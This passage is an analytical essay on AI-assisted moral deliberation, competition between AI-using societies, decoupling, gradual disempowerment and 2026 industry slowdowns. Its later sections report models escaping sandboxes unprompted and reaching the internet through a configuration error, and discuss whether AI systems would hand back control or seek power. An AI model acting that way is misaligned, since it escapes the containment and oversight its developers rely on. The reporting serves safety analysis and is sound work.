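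It is hard to deny that delaying moral progress harms the victims of existing wrongs. The claim that such progress comes from information, sympathy and criticism is roughly right, though it leaves out revolts by enslaved people and political luck. The objection that safeguards would block this progress depends mostly on whether AI can improve a society's values, which is partly an empirical question.

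### Correcting false beliefs

The best evidence concerns information. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory using evidence that addressed those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

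*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the paper and its analysis code applied different screening rules and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data on 2,044 people in September 2026 and still report a fall of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

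*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the method works in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. In the second experiment, people who chatted about an unrelated topic moved by only 1.4 points. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

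A single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. The first experiment could detect only large differences between versions, of six or seven points, so some of the features that seemed to have no effect may have a small one. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. Evidence seems to produce most of the effect, and Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

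These studies measure whether belief in a conspiracy theory falls, which makes people more accurate only when the theory is false. Most popular conspiracy theories are false, but the persuasion experiments found that an AI's false claims can persuade people about as well as true ones. Most participants also continued to believe their theory. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

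More accurate beliefs can lead people to treat others better, even if their values don't improve. Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves in the colonies lived better than labourers in England, and some of their readers presumably believed it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used AI dialogues to challenge ideas that have fed hatred of Jews for centuries. Someone who stopped believing that Jews secretly control the banks might still dislike Jews, but would have one less reason to treat them badly.

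AI can also respond quickly. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The experiments, run soon after each event, found that a chatbot could counter such theories while they were still forming. A rule that made people wait for a human expert would remove that advantage.

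We know much less about the effect of sympathy. When Costello and colleagues kept the AI from using evidence, it told more stories and appealed more to the harm that a belief does to others, but this had little effect. These experiments tested beliefs about whether a plot took place, on which a moving story has no bearing. They did not test questions such as how a prison should treat its inmates, where such a story may be very relevant.

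### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

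About five people, who never talk to one another, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the best. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

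In one experiment, a member of each group acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

The researchers also measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other. This figure rose by about eight points after people used the machine, equivalent to one person crossing from the minority to the majority in one group out of five. It did not rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The benefit may therefore come from mediation rather than from AI, though a machine that takes seconds could mediate for far more people.

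Two hundred people, chosen to represent the population, then used the machine in an online assembly that met for three one-hour sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share who wanted to make asylum easier to get rose from 39 to 51 percent. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42 to 57 percent. Progressives and conservatives would disagree about which of these changes were improvements, and the disagreement can't be resolved from the data. It is also unclear whether people would have changed their views in the same way without the machine, because every group used it.

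The study measured agreement and satisfaction with a text, and the machine could produce both in a group that was badly wrong. If four supporters of the slave trade and one Quaker had used it in 1788, the Quaker would have had some influence, because Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than their numbers (36 percent on average for minorities of 29 percent). But 96 percent of the machine's statements fell within the range of the members' own views. The five might well have endorsed something like the law that Parliament passed that year, which limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry. That law may have helped the people on board, but the trade continued, and no enslaved people would have been in the group.

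Tessler and colleagues recognise that agreement may be the wrong goal, but reply that a good statement can set out a disagreement fairly and that users may endorse it for that reason. They also note that the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* adds that much larger groups might get short, bland statements, and that people who never meet may not develop the trust and empathy that often come from talking face to face.

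In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes letting members of a group trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and veto the result. Each statement would also include a line naming the remaining conflicts of value. He has not yet tested the proposal, but these measures would make it harder for a group to mistake a vague text for a moral discovery.

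### Advice and representation

AI can also give moral advice to individuals. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. This shows that people like the advice, which is weak evidence that it is right. A British reader in 1750 might have preferred a clergyman who defended the slave trade to a Quaker who condemned it. The Hong Kong experiment on moral ratings does not show that AI improves moral judgment either, since it tested only whether chatbots could change the ratings. The finding that people became more intellectually humble after a reflective conversation with an AI is more encouraging, because people who admit they may be wrong are easier to correct, though they are also easier to mislead.

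AI systems might also take part in debates on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) compared three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities: discussing it themselves with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them after an interview, or giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most people preferred to join the discussion themselves. Sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

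These results again measure what people thought of a process. In earlier trials with simulated people, agents instructed to write at length or cooperate less had more influence on the budget, though neither has anything to do with having better reasons. When agents instead wrote policies in words, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Such easy agreement among AI systems should be given little weight.

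There is good evidence that AI can correct factual errors and help small groups agree, but hardly any that it improves values. That lack of evidence weakens the objection but does not defeat it, because no experiment has shown that novels or universities improve a society's values either, and few people would restrict them for that reason.

### What each safeguard would block

Limits on a single provider would interfere least with AI-assisted moral progress. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs used models from both OpenAI and Google, so the benefit does not seem to depend on one company. A limit would do some harm if it kept people from using a system that was much better than the rest. Rules that give other companies access to phones and apps, or that require publication of how models answer contested questions, would not have this drawback.

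Delay usually does little harm if it applies only to irreversible decisions. A parliament persuaded by AI-assisted argument could immediately reduce the number of prisoners, raise the minimum wage or ban cages for hens, because a later parliament could change its mind. But some of the best reforms, such as emancipation, are hard to reverse, and delaying them also does irreversible harm.

The rule could therefore exempt steps that only protect someone from harm and slow those that give someone power over others. Freeing a slave would go ahead at once, whereas giving AI systems the vote would wait. Some cases would be harder to classify. Closing a factory farm, for example, protects animals but also takes away people's livelihoods.

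Keeping many independent communities slows the spread of good and bad ideas alike. Suppose ten towns are considering a reform, and it takes three years of experience to find out whether it is good. Each year that a town has the reform is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. If all the towns adopt it now, they gain 100 over ten years if it is good, and lose 30 before they drop it if it is bad. If instead one town adopts it each year until the answer is clear, and the rest then follow or refuse, a good reform is worth

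10 + 9 + 8 + (7 × 7) = 76

while a bad one costs only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Caution costs 24 if the reform is good and saves 24 if it is bad, so it pays only when the reform is more likely to be bad than good. If a bad reform can't be undone, it costs 100 when everyone adopts it together and 27 when towns go one at a time. Caution then saves 73, and it pays unless the chance that the reform is good is above 73/97, or about 75 percent.

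This example treats the towns as if the same people gained and lost. The people whom the reform would protect in the tenth town may die before their town acts, and so get nothing from what the first town learns. But plurality also helps reform begin, because one willing town can try a change that no town would try if all ten had to decide together and most people opposed it. The Quakers gave up slavery decades before they could have persuaded Parliament to abolish it.

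A ban on AI throughout a deliberation conflicts most with AI-assisted progress, because it removes the kind of help best supported by evidence. Librarians and experts can replace some of that help, but few could respond within seconds to each person's own reasons on any subject. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, recommend using AI to make information easier to get while leaving the slow work of weighing reasons to people. This division is sensible, but an assistant that chooses which facts to present can still influence how people weigh them.

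A ban also does more than independence requires, since people can record their own views first, then use AI and see what changes.

### With AI and without it

Suppose a country is deciding whether to end solitary confinement in its prisons. It chooses 600 residents by lot and assigns them at random to 60 groups of ten. On the first weekend nobody uses AI. Everyone hears from prisoners, guards and victims of crime, then rates the proposal from 0 to 100, writes down their reasons, and answers twenty factual questions, such as how often prisoners attack someone after being in isolation. The groups then discuss the proposal, and everyone rates it again.

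On the second weekend, 45 of the groups use one of three AI systems from different providers, with 15 groups per system. The system may answer questions, give each member the best objection to their view, and draft a joint statement. The organisers keep a record of every exchange, and members can challenge any clause, as Zaghouani suggests. The other 15 groups get the same amount of time with a librarian and a human mediator.

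A month later, everyone meets again without AI. They discuss the question, rate the proposal for the last time, answer the factual questions again and explain their view in their own words. A longer gap would better test whether a change lasts, but prisoners would spend that time in isolation. The government could reduce this harm by suspending isolation for the most vulnerable prisoners until the decision, since a suspension would be easy to reverse.

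Suppose support averages 40 in every group after the first weekend. It then rises to 60 in the groups with AI and 44 in those without, and a month later it is 54 and 44. AI seems to have added ten points that lasted at least a month. Chance alone could easily produce a smaller gap, of up to eight points, between the 150 people using one system and those without AI. This estimate assumes that the changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so that the 150 people count as about 79 independent people.

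If support had instead risen to 54 in every group, including those without AI, the extra time and discussion would probably be the cause. AI would have been unnecessary, though it might still have saved the cost of librarians. The rise would not show that 54 is closer to the truth than 40, because everyone heard the same witnesses.

The results would be harder to interpret if all three AI systems shifted people's views in the same direction and the groups without AI did not shift. The systems might have found evidence that the librarians missed, or they might share a bias. If the people who corrected an error on the factual questions shifted most, evidence would be the better explanation. The organisers could also check the claims in the recorded exchanges and give the accurate ones, on paper, to the groups that had not used AI. If those groups then shifted too, the facts were probably responsible.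 If they did not, the organisers would have reason to suspect the systems' framing or persistence, although a printed list is also less persuasive than a reply to a person's own reasons.

If the three systems moved people's views in different directions, the choice of provider would have influenced the outcome, and a government should not base its decision on any one system. The unassisted groups could still be wrong, since they might have kept the prejudices they came with.

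A change of view that disappeared by the last meeting would suggest that people had deferred to the AI or had forgotten its reasons. They might still have been right while they deferred, just as someone can quit smoking on a doctor's good advice and start again a week later. A change that lasted would be better evidence of moral progress if people could also explain it and answer objections without help. But people can give fluent reasons for a false view, so even this would show only that they held the view independently of the AI.

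Finally, members might move closer together while the average stayed at 40. The mediator would have helped them agree, which may be useful if they have to write a law, but agreement would not be a sign of moral progress.

No result could prove that solitary confinement is wrong. The design can reveal deference, factual errors and dependence on one provider, and it leaves the moral judgement to the participants and the public. Most towns could not afford 600 participants, but a dozen towns considering the same question could each run five of the groups. Members may already be influenced by AI when they arrive, so the comparison measures only what the assisted round adds.

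### Does it matter who does the reasoning?

People who accept all of this evidence could still disagree about how much AI should help. Some think that taking part in moral reasoning is valuable whatever its results. Someone who treats prisoners decently only because an AI recommends it does the right thing without understanding why, and may not know what to do in the next case. On this view, citizens who leave moral questions to machines give up part of what makes their society their own. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people must deliberate themselves to gain benefits such as greater empathy, and CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues for AI that strengthens the human and relational side of democratic participation. Most people in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues also wanted to speak for themselves. This is a reason to offer them the chance, but it doesn't show that their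 participation would benefit anyone else.

Others think that results matter most. A prisoner who has spent a year in solitary confinement has little reason to care whether the public worked out for itself that this was cruel. If an AI system could have convinced people sooner, insisting that they reach that conclusion unaided prolongs prisoners' suffering for the sake of other people's moral education. I find no good answer to this objection where the wrong is severe and the AI's evidence is easy to check.

 

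The two views have much the same practical implications for now. Nobody can yet show that an AI system's moral judgement is reliable, and people can test it only if some of them still form their own judgements. Someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to preserve unassisted reasoning. Someone who values participation can accept substantial help from AI, because a person who learns the facts from an AI and then thinks about them is still taking part, much as Clarkson's readers were.

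Safeguards for collective reflection would conflict with moral progress if AI's moral advice proved better than people's own judgement over a long period. Suppose an AI system had persuaded Parliament to abolish the slave trade in 1750, using arguments that its members could not follow. British ships would have carried well over a million fewer people into slavery. It is hard to believe that letting Parliament work this out for itself could outweigh that, so participation cannot matter more than everything else. But members who could not follow the arguments for abolition would have had no way to tell that the system was wrong if it later gave them equally impressive arguments for bringing the trade back.

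## Can the safeguards survive competition?

When Parliament debated abolishing the slave trade, the trade's defenders warned that foreign rivals would take over whatever Britain gave up. They were partly right, since Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian ships went on carrying enslaved people to Cuba and Brazil for decades after Britain banned the trade in 1807. Britain could risk stopping early partly because it had the strongest navy in the world, which it then used to make others stop too.

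If a country slows down to reflect collectively while its rivals let AI transform their economies, the rivals could become powerful enough for their values to prevail, whatever the country concludes. How serious this problem is depends largely on how much the safeguards slow the country down.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

Suppose two economies start out equal. One lets AI systems do as much as they can and grows by 10 percent a year. The other holds AI back and grows by 2 percent. After 20 years, the slower economy's size relative to the faster one is

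(1.02 / 1.10)²⁰ ≈ 0.22

The slower economy has still grown by about half, so its people are richer than they were. But its share of the two economies' combined output has fallen from 50 to 18 percent.

If a safeguard costs only 0.1 points of growth a year, the result is

(1.099 / 1.10)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

Few governments would give up something they valued to avoid a loss of 2 percent over 20 years.

Competition can also change which values shape the world without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten societies start with equal output. Nine are careful and grow at 2 percent a year, while the tenth grows at 10 percent. The tenth will have a third of their combined output after 20 years and 83 percent after 50.

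A single delay does much less harm than permanently slower growth. If a country postpones everything by a year and then grows at 10 percent like its rivals, its economy stays about 9 percent smaller than theirs but falls no further behind.

A society can also survive having a smaller economy than its neighbors. Switzerland's economy is much smaller than Germany's, and it still governs itself. The gap becomes dangerous when the larger country can conquer the smaller one, buy up what it depends on, or lure away its people. AI might make conquest easier, because a lead in military technology can matter more than a lead in economic output.

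### What each safeguard would cost

Nobody has measured what the four safeguards would do to growth, so the following figures only illustrate how they might compare.

Unassisted deliberation is probably the cheapest safeguard. If every worker spent two of about 220 working days a year deliberating without AI, output would fall by less than 1 percent, and growth could then continue as before. Assemblies chosen by lot would cost far less. A country can adopt unassisted deliberation alone, because its citizens keep up their skills and get an independent check on their opinions whatever other countries do.

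Limits on a single AI provider might reduce growth slightly more. Rules that make it easier to switch assistants could raise growth by increasing competition, but breaking up the leading company might slow its research. If the limits lowered growth by a net 0.1 points a year, the loss would be the 2 percent in the example. The EU can impose such limits alone, since few companies would abandon hundreds of millions of customers. A small country has less leverage over a foreign provider, and it can't do much about companies elsewhere training their models in similar ways.

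The economic cost of independent communities falls mostly on their own members. Suppose communities that produce 5 percent of a country's output give up AI and grow at 2 percent a year, while everyone else grows at 10 percent. After 20 years the country's economy is about 4 percent smaller than it would have been, but the communities' share of it has fallen to little more than 1 percent. Their members may not mind being relatively poor until richer neighbours start to outbid them for land. A country can keep such communities without foreign cooperation, but it may have to protect their land and legal rights from the majority.

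The economic cost of slowing irreversible decisions can range from almost nothing to more than that of all the other safeguards combined, depending on the decision. Waiting ten years before giving AI systems the vote might barely affect growth. Holding back AI throughout the economy for ten years, at the growth rates above, would leave a country's economy at less than half its former size relative to others. A country can delay a decision alone only when the decision is its own, such as who may vote in its elections. If any country can take a step that affects everyone, a country that waits may just let another one decide.

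Competition therefore threatens some safeguards much more than others. Most could survive it if their designers kept them narrow. The exception is delaying powerful AI, which would probably require rivals to cooperate or to find some way to compete without letting the competition determine what people value.

### Pausing competition or decoupling it

Christiano used "competition" to mean activities such as making money, fighting wars and running political campaigns, and "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Rivals could pause competition until they had finished deliberating, but they would have to stop fighting and halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage. He did not dismiss a pause, but thought it uncertain and distant enough that people would probably need a stopgap.

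His stopgap was decoupling, in which competition continues but people try to keep it from affecting the results of their deliberation. Suppose two rival countries each hand over trade, research and defence to AI systems. Their citizens argue about religion, animals and the rights of AI, and when they reach a conclusion, they tell the systems how to use the accumulated resources. A country's economy can then grow at 10 percent while its people deliberate as slowly as they like.

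This requires AI systems to do what their owners intend and give back control of the resources when asked, perhaps decades later. In the meantime, they have to protect people from war, poverty and manipulation, and compete about as well as systems built with less care. If people had to check so many of the systems' decisions that one country's growth fell from 10 percent a year to 7 while its rivals kept growing at 10, its economy would fall to 58 percent of its initial size relative to theirs in 20 years. And if the most competitive systems were ones that sought power for themselves, each country would be under pressure to build those, and the future would depend on whatever goals they happened to have.

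Even well-behaved systems would sometimes need instructions. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that competition tends to produce strange situations in which an AI system cannot tell what its owner would want, and perhaps the owner doesn't know either. Suppose a rival offers an alliance on condition that both countries grant citizenship to AI systems. The citizens would have to settle a moral question by the rival's deadline, which decoupling was supposed to prevent.

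Christiano conceded that persuasion would be hard to separate from deliberation, because people learn through the same conversations that let others manipulate them, and keeping groups apart only postpones the problem until they meet again. He did not fully expect a solution.

He also worried about shifts in the balance of power. Suppose the two countries start out equal and negotiate slowly over how to share the future. If one country's AI systems increase its wealth by 10 percent a year and the other's by 8 percent, the first will be two and a half times as rich after 50 years and may no longer want equal terms. Before either knew who would win, both would have preferred to promise each other respect. If they ran out of time, he suggested, they could agree to avoid finding out who was ahead until they had settled the terms. Or the winner could later use a detailed simulation to work out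 what the two would have agreed. He called these ideas weird. The first would also make governing hard, because a government wouldn't know whether its country was ahead.

The politics would also be difficult. Limits on persuasion hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising, or whose views are most persuasive in heated arguments. They might try to use these advantages before the limits took effect. A country that is behind in AI might prefer a pause that makes AI less valuable, while the leading country might prefer decoupling because it would stay ahead. People who only care that something from Earth spreads through the universe may want neither, since competition already pushes in that direction.

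Christiano originally imagined that biological humans would have at least ten years to deliberate, possibly a generation, but later said this might be unrealistic. His best guess, which he did not think very likely, was that quick agreements would first protect slower people from losing too much, and that people would then make up their minds at different times over years or decades. AI systems would presumably do much of the negotiating, so people would have to rely on them for the terms of their own deliberation.

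### Does competition keep deliberation sound?

Christiano also found the prospect of losing competition a little frightening, because competition now helps weed out bad habits of thought. If AI systems protected the wealth of a community that reasoned badly, that community could spend enormous resources on projects that nobody really liked.

Wei Dai asked whether competition had done much more than correct a few such communities. In his view, current standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread mostly through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to raise their standard of living. Perhaps almost nobody knows how to deliberate well without such pressure. If so, a society that no longer faced it could drift into worse and worse habits of thought.

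Christiano replied that they disagreed about how many people would go wrong. Competition is a useful check if only a few would, and progress depends on it if nearly everyone would. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and noted that many cases of severe backsliding seem to require insecure property and threats of violence, which a successful decoupling would remove.

Dai thought he was living through a severe decline, though he didn't claim direct evidence of a permanent one, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. In policy discussions where he lived, people had begun to judge arguments partly by the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, people close to him had become certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and he could not talk them out of it.

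He suggested two ways this could happen. People hold some beliefs partly to signal intelligence or loyalty, so beliefs can drift at random, as fashions in clothes do. New technology, such as cable news and social media, can also unintentionally disrupt good habits of argument. Dai wondered what would happen to discussion once AI systems did the competing, because people now think and speak largely to gain status, allies and careers.

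This disagreement helps explain why Christiano guessed that bad deliberation would lose 10 percent of the future's potential value through easier failures and another 10 percent through harder ones, while Dai guessed that it would lose more than half in total. Christiano thought that competitive discipline might halve the easier failures but would do little about most of the harder ones. On his figures, giving up that discipline would lose about 5 percent of the future's potential value. Decoupling would be worth that loss if competition would otherwise lose more by distorting people's values. Dai's figure can't settle whether to decouple, because he didn't estimate how much of the loss competition would prevent and how much it would cause. Even Christiano considered bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment, though he guessed that people invested 10 to 100 times less in dealing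 with it.

Slavery suggests that competition tests some beliefs much better than others. A society that plants its crops at the wrong time will go hungry, but one that wrongly believes it may enslave people can grow rich, as the American South did from cotton. Competition may therefore help preserve the sound reasoning about facts that Dai feared losing, while leaving profitable moral errors uncorrected or even rewarding them.

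Political competition works differently from competition between economies. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that political competition serves democracy better than deliberation does. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people look for agreement, from argument, in which each side tries to win. When two strong parties argue over what they would do in government, voters know whom to blame if the winner governs badly. Rules that require agreement let people bargain instead of reasoning, because no institution can guarantee good faith. For example, a stubborn juror with time to spare can hold out until the others give in so they can go home.

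Shapiro adds that the House of Lords deliberated best after it lost most of its power in 1911. The filibuster that stopped the anti-lynching bill in 1922 also supports his case, since a rule meant to protect debate let a minority prevent a vote.

But party competition did not give British voters a way to end the slave trade. In the early 1790s the prime minister, William Pitt, and his rival, Charles James Fox, both spoke for abolition, so changing the government would not have achieved it. Shapiro also wants decisions to reflect how many people want something rather than how intensely they want it. The abolitionists began as a small group with intense convictions. And if most voters consulted the same assistant, both parties would have a reason to tailor their policies to its advice.

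His argument is still a good reason to keep citizens' assemblies advisory and not to require their members to agree. Parties could then fight an election over an assembly's recommendations, and a minority could not use the assembly to block a law.

### Safeguards without power behind them

A safeguard could remain law despite competition while the people it protects lose the power to use it. British families who boycotted slave-grown sugar in 1791 had influence because merchants needed customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could erode most such influence even if no AI system tried to seize power.

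Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies therefore depend on people to make things and to buy them. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and produce most of the culture, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

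Competition drives this process. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI systems decide faster, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fear one that does not. Attempts to correct the problem in one place can make it worse elsewhere. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore the public.

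They recommend measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces wealth, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may end up in places where people have the least power, and where a citizens' assembly could have no effect.

One critic, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power if engineers solved alignment. People who own capital would still have an income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where their rivalry was heading. Because there are so few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly, they could probably agree to stop before they lost control. The critic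 guesses that total disempowerment with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, thinks ordinary competition could create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its owner, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Others have added that an aligned assistant does not necessarily make its owner wiser. If someone would rather not question their religion or think about an unpleasant risk, an assistant that respects this is doing what its owner wants.

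The critic is probably right that a small elite could protect itself more easily than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But this does little to save collective reflection, because a society in which a few dozen people hold all the power no longer decides together what to value. Both sides therefore give a reason to limit the power of AI providers early, while governments still need voters.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment extend current trends but leave out the conflict those trends would provoke. People respond to what they expect of AI as well as to what it does, so they may organise against it, or split into hostile camps, long before it can replace them. This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer that growing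 economic and political pressure could prevent this. Still, organised opposition can change the course of a technology, and in 2026 some of it came from inside the AI companies.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Several AI companies slowed down in 2026, mainly to make their systems safer rather than to give society time to think. Their slowdown is therefore evidence about whether competitors can hold back, but only indirect evidence about safeguards for collective reflection.

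In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, it dropped that promise, and under its new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The original promise applied only to Anthropic, which could change it at any time.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate pause.

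Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that a few weeks later OpenAI paused advanced training and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted about two weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

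In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had blocked internet access during training and fixed the flaws it found. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

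On September 29, during the pause, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord covers more of the industry than any one company's promise, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared speed limit. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until they could monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. The article gives scores of 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. Perplexity is normally at least 1, so these figures are presumably logarithms or a related measure.

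A shared measure would help companies check on one another, but Pachocki did not propose an initial limit, and nobody had agreed to one. He also conceded that new reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore obey a limit and still gain an advantage over its competitors.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November until January. He said no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company wanted stronger safeguards first and was moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as safety and monitoring. Smaller research projects continued. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed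 human intelligence.

None of these steps was legally binding. The letter and the speed limit remained proposals, and most of the actual slowing was the work of single companies:

| Step | Who took it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | From 2023 to February 2026 |
| August training pause | OpenAI | About two weeks |
| September training pause | OpenAI | 11 days |
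| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Signed on 29 September, with no end date announced |
| Delay of the next flagship model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January |

The pauses show that a company can stop for days or weeks without an agreement, which we would not expect on a strict reading of the competitive argument. But they were short, and OpenAI had its own reasons to contain models that could break into other people's systems, so it gained something from stopping even if no rival did. A company would gain much less by waiting for the public to finish a moral debate. The longest-lasting part of OpenAI's response was the security work, which it needed anyway.

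Anthropic's delay is a somewhat better test, because Amodei chose it without an emergency. It also puts the company at a real competitive disadvantage. *AI #196*, a late-November newsletter by the blogger thezvi, mentions new models from both OpenAI and Google. However, Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, so it could wait more easily than a smaller company. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

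The same incidents weaken the case for decoupling. When OpenAI had its agents test its defences, they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. The test called for this, but in the earlier incidents agents escaped without being asked to. People could hardly leave trade and defence to such systems for a generation and trust them to hand back control.

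A country that leads in AI may have more room to slow down than growth calculations suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy American methods and learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone and keep its lead, though limits on computing power would shrink it.

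By these estimates, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up at most about a fifth of the lead. The argument does not apply to a pause of many years, during which Chinese companies could develop their own methods. It is also less reassuring for a single American company, whose domestic rivals may be only weeks behind and could overtake it during a pause that would hardly affect the country's position.

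A national law would deal with that problem by making every American company bear the same cost. Amodei argued on 30 November that only legislation could ensure widespread compliance, and proposed mandatory testing, with a regulator able to block the release of dangerous models. Such a law might help companies that could already afford to comply, and it would not bind other countries. His plan was still a proposal at the start of December.
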